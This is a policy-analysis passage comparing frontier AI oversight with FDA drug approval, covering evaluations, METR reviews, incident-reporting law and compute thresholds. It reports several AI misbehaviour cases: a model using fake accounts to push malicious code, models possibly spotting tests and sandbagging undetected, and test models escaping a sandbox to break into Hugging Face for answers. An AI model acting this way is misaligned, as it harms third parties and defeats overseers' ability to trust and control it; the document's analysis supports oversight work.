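Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under its third-level protections, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to stop. In February 2026 it replaced its general commitment to pause with the two narrower promises to delay. That August, while OpenAI was holding back part of Astra's training, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the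 two companies' usual roles.

Some revisions have made sense. In 2023 nobody knew which abilities would appear first or which safeguards would work, and a company bound to its first draft might have spent its effort on the wrong dangers. The companies have also tightened some rules, as OpenAI did when it extended monitoring to more of its training. The FDA changes its requirements too, and in 2026 it loosened one of the most important. But a drug company whose trial goes badly can't change the FDA's standard.

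### The 2023 commitments

Companies' promises to the government are another test. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company got credit for an item only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety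 group that includes Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. That commitment matters most for a model like R-9 because no later decision can undo the theft of its weights.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defenses against theft in detail. Some signatories mostly don't build their own models, so the commitment to protect model weights barely applied to them. Wang and colleagues mainly blamed the commitments' design, because the White House had created no way to check whether companies kept their promises. They recommended that commitments specify exactly what would count as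 keeping them, and that companies report publicly on their actions after, for example, six months.

Under such an arrangement, outsiders can't tell a company that privately kept its word from one that ignored it. Meta and Nvidia, which scored zero on protecting model weights, were among the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026.

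## Can an outsider know enough to decide?

When OpenAI's leaders judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, they relied mostly on tests that OpenAI had designed and run. An outside body would have had to start with the same tests. The FDA is in a similar position, because drug companies run nearly all the trials it reviews. An outsider's decision therefore depends on how much of the developer's evidence it can see and on an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. The law gives the FDA access to the evidence and a standard for judging it. The outsiders who examined AI models in 2026 had only the access the developer allowed and no agreed standard.

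### What counts as proof that a drug works

Before approving a drug, the FDA must find "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress defined the phrase in 1962 as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, on the basis of which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug does what its label says.

The agency's rules define an adequate trial. The company must state the trial's aim and its method of analysis. It must compare the drug with a placebo, another dose, an established treatment, no treatment or, in some cases, the records of earlier patients. It must assign patients to groups in a way that minimizes bias, ordinarily at random, and measure their response by a reliable method. Neither uncontrolled studies nor the opinions of doctors who have used the drug can be the sole basis for approval. In a 1973 case about these rules,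 the Supreme Court wrote that physicians' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous".

By convention, a trial succeeds if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time. A useless drug will therefore beat a placebo by luck in about 1 trial in 40. If the FDA asks for two successful trials, the chance falls to 1 in 1,600. Since 1997 the law has let the agency accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body. In February 2026 the FDA moved to a single pivotal trial, which gives up some of the protection of a second trial unless reviewers compensate by asking for a stronger result.

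### Why a stranger can check a randomized trial

Suppose the maker of G-17 divides 400 gout patients at random, half to the pill and half to a placebo. Over six months, 60 patients on the pill have an attack and 90 on the placebo do. If the pill had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance in about two of every 1,000 trials. An FDA statistician can work that out without meeting any patients, because the company assigned them at random instead of choosing who took the pill. The two groups may differ in age, diet or kidney function, but the calculation already allows for those differences because they result from the same random assignment.

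Other features of the trial keep the company's preferences from biasing the results. The protocol defines in advance what will count as an attack, so the company cannot choose the most flattering measure after seeing the results. Neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes do not affect what they report. The company could still falsify its records, as Merrell did with MER/29, so the FDA also inspects clinics and reanalyzes individual patients' data.

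Trials are much worse at detecting rare harms. If 3,000 people take G-17 and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. (When a harm has not occurred among *n* people, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3 divided by *n*.) At that rate, G-17 would cause liver failure in 1,000 of its first million users. The FDA accepts this uncertainty because it can withdraw a drug later.

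### What companies tell the public about a refusal

The FDA sees the full evidence, but for most of its history the public learned about refusals only from the companies. Peter Lurie and colleagues could compare the two accounts because they worked at the agency. Their 2015 study in the *BMJ* checked each statement in 61 refusals from 2008 to 2013, known as complete response letters, against the company's press release, if there was one.

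The letters contained 687 separate statements about what was wrong with the applications, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14 percent. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and 19 of the companies said so. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned it.

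A press release is not supposed to reproduce a technical letter, and many of the 687 statements must have been minor. But the deaths mattered, and investors could have learned from the missing requests for new trials that a drug was years away from approval.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters in which it had refused to approve a drug, all for drugs that it later approved. That September it added 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and said it would release new letters promptly after sending them. The FDA removes trade secrets before publishing the letters. The September announcement did not cover clinical holds.

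Nobody could repeat Lurie's study for AI models, because there is no official letter to compare with the company's account. For example, when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, the public learned the reasons from OpenAI itself.

### What a test of a model can show

Testers can prove that R-9 has an ability much more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. If R-9 coaches a novice through making a pathogen, they have proved that it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly, stopped too soon or left out a tool that a determined user would have. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be a good deal higher.

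In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. With the help of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, it still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

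For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of online access. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

Companies have the same trouble with their own tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning the models now score so high that the results no longer show how much better one model is than another.

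Part of the method for testing drugs does carry over to AI models. Testers could randomly assign 50 novices to use R-9 and 50 to use only the internet, then set all of them a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills. An outsider could check the result as the FDA checks a drug trial. If 20 finished with R-9 and 10 without it, the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 percentage points, but a larger study would narrow that range.

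The method fails for R-9's safeguards because the testers' requests are not a random sample of the requests that users will send. If testers sent 3,000 forbidden requests and the classifiers stopped every one, fewer than 1 request in 1,000 would probably get through, provided that future users asked in the same way. But people who want a pathogen will search for a way past the classifiers and share whatever works, whereas patients do not search for a way to make a drug hurt them. What R-9 can do may also change after the test, as users connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it. The G-17 that patients take in ten years will be the same chemical that the trial tested.

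### The UK institute's test of two Astra models

The clearest outside measurement of 2026 came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It wanted to know whether a model could break into a well-protected company network without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

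GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The control, an earlier model called GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result does not describe what a customer could do with the public version. That was reasonable, because the institute was measuring what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team and the setup error are weaknesses if the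 test is used to judge how a bank would fare.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives 95 percent confidence that it would succeed at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions. More runs of the same test would not reduce the remaining doubt, which is about the conditions.

The institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, a rating that depends on how they perform against hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covered different targets. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of them, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones. OpenAI's own staff had watched the model break into a hardened operating system. The findings don't conflict, because the targets differed, but they show how much a rating can depend on what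 the tester means by "hardened".

In response to the result, the British government's cyber security centre told organizations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's findings confirmed the company's rating, but they were published on December 1, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, so in this case outside testing played no part in the decision to release.

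### When a model recognizes a test

Drug researchers hide who gets the drug because patients and doctors can know they are in a trial. The drug itself cannot respond to being tested, but an AI model may detect that a task looks artificial and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

The UK institute and Anthropic had this disagreement in October. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and both saw newer models behave better. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because Anthropic had trained them better or because they were more aware of being tested.

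The difference matters to anyone deciding on a release. If the training worked, the good behavior should continue once customers have the model, but if the models learned to spot tests, the good results predict little. Running the same tests again cannot show which explanation is right, because both fit the scores. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibility that Anthropic's models recognize tests more often than the company believes. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra, when told to, could underperform on purpose without being caught, which suggests that low scores deserve some suspicion too.

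Testers can make their tasks more realistic or compare a model's behavior in tests with logs of its real work. But realistic tests get harder to build as models improve, and the logs belong to the company.

### Nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable

Even if tests measured the risk perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether it was low enough. Aviation regulators ask designers to show that a system failure that would bring down an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI companies describe acceptable risk with words such as "sufficiently minimize" or "low".

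The same words can describe very different risks. Suppose five developers each accept a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 percent. If each accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance instead, it is about half a percent. A careful person could call either annual risk "low" for a single company.

The lack of agreement is about more than wording, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Standards bodies wrote most AI risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models existed. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and say that emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management.

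The FDA does not use a number for safety either. Its reviewers weigh a drug's harms against its benefits and accept much more harm from a cancer drug than from a gout pill. But they have decades of earlier decisions to compare with, and the harms they weigh have usually happened to someone in a trial. No AI catastrophe of the kind the companies' thresholds describe has happened, so a model's reviewers have to estimate the chance of one without a past rate to go on.

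### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It argued that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that it could hardly have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

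METR examined the argument and published its review on October 20 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

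Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

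METR's reason for agreeing matters because it will not last. In an invented example, a model has a 2 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 5 percent chance of being misaligned in a way that would lead it to cause one, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05 percent. If a later model is 80 percent likely to have the ability and nothing else changes, the risk rises fortyfold, to 2 percent. A reviewer who relies on the low chance that a model has the ability must reassess the risk of every stronger model.

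Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reached a similar split verdict on Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The Supreme Court's warning about physicians' beliefs also applies fairly well to a staff survey. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

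In both reviews, METR thought that the risk was probably low but that Anthropic had not shown this. When a company has similarly failed to prove that its drug works, the FDA sends a complete response letter, even if its reviewers suspect that the drug is effective. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide on the same principle. Anthropic, however, could go ahead because its policy gives outside reviewers no power to stop it.

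METR got much better access in the autumn. For a second review of the August report, covering its section on automated research, Anthropic shared a private version and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions,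 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This arrangement is better than the October one because readers know roughly what is missing, but they still cannot check the reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain how to put it together.

### The OpenAI dismissals

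METR learns a good deal by talking to a company's employees. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in a dispute that involved those conversations. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that an internal investigation had found the researchers mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

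A week later, OpenAI said it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni over a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further detail.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had itself brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no other explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.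 He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three were careless with secrets or whether the company punished them for being frank. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may have a legitimate rule and apply it harshly to people it finds troublesome. Either way, an employee who has to answer an assessor's question now knows that colleagues who dealt with METR lost their jobs, but not exactly why, so the safest course is to say less.

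### What better access could fix, and what it could not

A law or a binding contract could settle much of the trouble over staff by listing what employees may tell an assessor and forbidding the company to punish them for disclosing it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to their superiors, but a private evaluator such as METR is neither.

Rules could also set who sees the evidence and for how long. Jurkovic and colleagues could have tested Anthropic's claims about monitoring if they had been able to read the monitoring records, and METR's later access shows that a company can open its files when it wants to. Redaction is a harder problem, because a rival could use a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research. The FDA handles this by seeing everything and publishing less, and federal law punishes its staff for leaking trade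 secrets. A government reviewer of AI could work the same way. METR is in a weaker position, because it cannot stop a company from going ahead and its influence comes from what it can publish.

Access rules could also borrow the protocol used in drug trials. A developer could file its tests before running them and state which result would mean that a model had crossed a threshold, so that it could not decide what a score meant after seeing it. There is no technical obstacle to this, though the first plans would need frequent revision as models reached the top scores on the tests.

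Some gaps would remain even if assessors could read all of a company's files. Nobody yet has a reliable way to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities or to tell good behavior from behavior put on for a test. In the November reviews, for example, METR and Anthropic's researchers looked at the same private evidence, and both were unsure what it meant.

When Congress required well-controlled investigations of new drugs in 1962, companies could use a method that already worked. Doctors and statisticians had worked out the modern randomized trial in the 1940s, most famously in a British study of streptomycin for tuberculosis published in 1948. A similar law for AI today would require a kind of proof that nobody yet knows how to produce, at least on whether a model that behaves well in tests will continue to do so afterwards.

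## What would an outside body approve, and when?

Besides better tests, an approval agency would need to know which product it is judging and when the developer must ask permission. Drug law specifies both. The FDA reviews a particular molecule made in a particular way, and the maker of G-17 must file its IND before the first volunteer takes a pill. R-9's developer, by contrast, can change the model every week and use it for months without selling it to anyone.

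### What approval regulation depends on

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether rules like the FDA's could work for frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. A rule that only requires a company to test its product or report the results does not qualify.

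Combining the two powers changes how companies behave. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would need to convince itself, so the company runs more tests. A drug company earns most from its newest products and always has others in development, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge them. Frontier AI developers also depend on a stream of new products, so the same incentive would probably work on them.

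Several features of the drug industry make FDA approval workable. Officials can identify the molecule and the company responsible for it. They know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often many of these harms occur. A company would struggle to hide a trial, because hospitals and ethics boards are involved, or to sell much of an unapproved drug, because insurers will not pay for it.

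### Where the fit is weak

The first difficulty is defining the product. G-17 is the same molecule in every trial, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. A model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. Suppose R-9's developer trains it for another week on chemistry papers and gives it a web browser, and a customer then fine-tunes it for drug discovery. There are now four versions, and evidence about one may not hold for the others. The customer may also make choices that affect safety without knowing enough about the model to test them.

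Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can measure the risks well enough. Any list of harms may be incomplete, and nobody may be able to say how likely the listed harms are. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, resembles the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Both tend to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

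A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but a pathogen made with a model's help could reach any country. Approval in one country therefore protects people less if developers elsewhere face weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell think common international standards would matter far more for AI than for drugs.

Enforcement is difficult too. Officials could detect the data centers that a large training run needs, but cheaper training would let more developers work unnoticed. Even the FDA cannot always get companies to complete follow-up studies. Companies made 85 commitments to run further studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26.

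Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of the large samples and well-defined risks that drug reviewers rely on. They do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible, and they take no position on whether approval regulation is the best system for drugs.

### What regulators could borrow

Carpenter and Ezell advise starting with lighter rules and learning from them. Registration and incident reports would show officials which risks they can measure, and developers and governments could gradually agree on standard tests. American drug regulation grew in a similar way over more than half a century, and its requirements followed advances in pharmacology and statistics. They also point to Europe, which long had looser drug rules than the United States and later tightened them. That is some evidence against the fear that strict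 countries always end up lowering their standards to compete.

If rules are phased in slowly, the worst AI disasters might leave a society unable to correct its mistakes. Advocates of approval, including Stein and Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, see catastrophic risk as a reason for strict rules from the start. Congress did strengthen American drug law after disasters, but Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people, and a pandemic that AI helped cause could kill millions.

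Advocates can also answer the objection about defining the product, because the law helped to define it for drugs. The FDA sorts changes to the way a company makes an approved drug by how much they could affect the drug. A major change needs approval first, a moderate one generally needs only notice, and a minor one goes in an annual report. An AI regulator could require approval when R-9 receives substantial new training or permission to run code, but not when it receives small corrections. Predicting which changes matter is difficult, since developers sometimes discover a model's new abilities only after training it. But companies reviewing their own models have the same problem. Anthropic, for instance, must decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last.

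### Harm before release

A drug that fails in the laboratory usually stays on a shelf, where it is unlikely to hurt the public. But an AI model can do harm while it is still on a company's servers, because a thief can copy it, an employee can misuse it, or it can act in ways nobody intended.

The version a company uses internally may also be more dangerous than the one it releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request and use for research. An internal model may also be able to read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. A company that uses such a model to build its successor relies on it long before customers see either model.

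The IND comes just before a drug is first given to people. A regulator could require approval for an AI model at any of at least five points. At each later point, the reviewer would know more, but more harm could already have happened.

| Gate placed before | What a reviewer could examine | What could already have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans and security, but no model | Nothing involving this model |
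| Tests of dangerous abilities | The test plan, the containment and early results | Theft of a partly trained model, or misbehavior during training |
| Routine internal use | Test results | An escape during testing |
| Release to customers | Test results and records of internal use | Sabotage or misuse inside the company |
| Publication of the weights | All of this, and records of customers' use | Misuse by customers |

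### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype without the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity, to see the full extent of their abilities. The models ran in a closed environment with no direct internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They also got into a small number of accounts on other services.

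Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said the evidence suggested the models were fixated on solving the test. It deactivated the prototype, which it had never intended to release. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who said the agent had cheated at its task rather than gone rogue. Either way, a company that had no part in the test suffered a break-in.

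Requiring approval before release would not have helped, because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. Senator Warner's 45 days of access and the voluntary review in the June order are both scheduled relative to a release. A review of Sol's public version would not have covered Sol with its protections reduced. OpenAI's own rule to halt at Critical did not help either, because the company had underestimated the prototype.

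Salvador's proposal would have applied early enough, because developers would need approval before large-scale training. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wants independent examination before internal use, but that examination would need a hacking test like the one that caused the harm here. The maker of G-17, by contrast, can run its first toxicity tests on rats instead of people.

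The closest equivalent of an IND would be a filing before the dangerous test. In it, the developer would describe how it would contain the models, who would watch them and how staff would shut them down. A reviewer could not have known about the undiscovered flaw, but could have asked what would happen if the models got out. OpenAI's later decision to monitor this kind of work suggests the question would have been useful.

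### What the reporting laws missed

The law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the incident to any American authority. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and the incident shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the risk condition was the hardest to meet. They argued that reporting should not depend on such conditions, because officials often need a report to find out whether an incident meets them.

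California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover incidents in which systems from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

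OpenAI did notify the European Union. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the break-in reportable there but warn that future incidents may not be. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that even a reported incident need not lead to an independent investigation. A drug sponsor must report unexpected deaths during trials, and the FDA can inspect the records.

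### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

The break-in came six months after the date to which Kwon and Casper had traced the law. They compared three enacted frameworks and Senator Hawley's federal bill, looking for ways in which a model used only inside a company could escape oversight. They found three gaps, and all four texts had some version of each:

- **Unclear scope.** It is uncertain when internal research becomes a use that the rules cover.
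- **Assessment at fixed points.** Rules written for finished products don't suit a system that its developer keeps training and connecting to other systems.
- **Missing information.** Officials cannot see which internal systems exist or what they can do, and so may not know whom to question.

| Framework | Does internal use count? | What if the system changes? | What can officials see? |
|---|---|---|---|
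| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use; the boundaries are untested | The developer judges whether a change is material | A general safety framework and serious incidents; detailed reports only once a model is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in part; some duties depend on "extensive" use, which the law does not define | Quarterly summaries; the company sets its own criteria for other updates | Confidential summaries without the underlying data |
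| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, but only for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers |
| Hawley's bill | Developers must supply material on request, but the ban on noncompliant deployment applies only when a system leaves their custody | The bill treats deployment as a single event | Code, training data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

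As an example of the second gap, suppose R-9's developer sends California a summary in January, then gives the model a little more training and a few new permissions every day. No single change seems important enough to report, so the developer may report nothing until the April summary, which need not include the test data. The state also keeps these summaries confidential. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped a requirement to publish the risk assessments of internal models.

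Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a system does. A regulator could step in when the company relies on the system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards, but the regulator would often have to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify but might not reflect how dangerous the model is. They also suggest that regulators could enforce the rules on internal use by barring a company from releasing models until it complied with them.

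### What companies could disclose

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out what a company could report without waiting for an incident. Their list covers internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It includes models that customers also use, if the developer gives them privileged work such as writing training data. They would give priority to four questions:

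1. Which worrying behaviors does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
2. How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. If R-9 began producing training data for its successor on day 20, the company would report then. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would see the sensitive parts. A company might rush its reports if changes came often, or avoid looking closely for faults it would have to disclose.

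Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures that overlap with this list: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. These would help outsiders see when internal work is speeding up.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports without access to the models. As a partial remedy, they cite an assessment in which four developers, including Google and Meta, let METR examine their strongest in-house models. A regulator would learn from the reports where to look, but a company could still go ahead on the day it filed one.

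### Which models the law covers

Every drug, weak or strong, needs an IND before its first trial in people. AI laws instead try to identify dangerous models in advance, usually by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". At a million billion operations a second each, 10,000 chips would need about 116 days to do that many. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that New York's bill at the time also required at least $100 million in training costs.

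The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's, and it creates only a presumption, which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's definition has no such exceptions.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, which put them below the higher line (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the models did not fall below the line because the count left out a stage of training that California includes.

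If R-9 took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk, but California would not count it as a frontier model. California would therefore not require its developer to publish a risk summary when releasing it, even if R-9 could guide an undergraduate through making a pathogen. If the developer had also trained a model large enough to qualify, it would be a frontier developer, but its main duties would concern that larger model.

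The mismatch will probably grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from many tests on a single scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

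Growing budgets and cheaper chips push more models over the same thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute, concludes that regulators must either handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would leave fewer models to regulate, but would also exempt more models like R-9.

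Compute is still useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and officials can check it against data center records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then help decide what safeguards those models need. Under that approach, the threshold should be low enough to catch some harmless models, since later tests can clear them.

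Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to pass common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss is a better guide to a model's ability than compute, because it also falls when algorithms improve. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that trains models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

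A definition based on dangerous abilities, like the one in Warner's July bill, avoids these problems, but no one can tell whether the law applies to a model until it has been tested. A regulator could avoid that difficulty by covering every new model from any company that spends heavily on AI, much as the FDA covers every new drug. It would then review many harmless models, and could still miss a dangerous one that a small company trained cheaply.

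### After the weights are public

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it by switching it off. The developer can also improve the classifiers, block an abusive customer and check its logs to see what people did. The European Commission can order a developer to take such a model off the European market, and the order would work.

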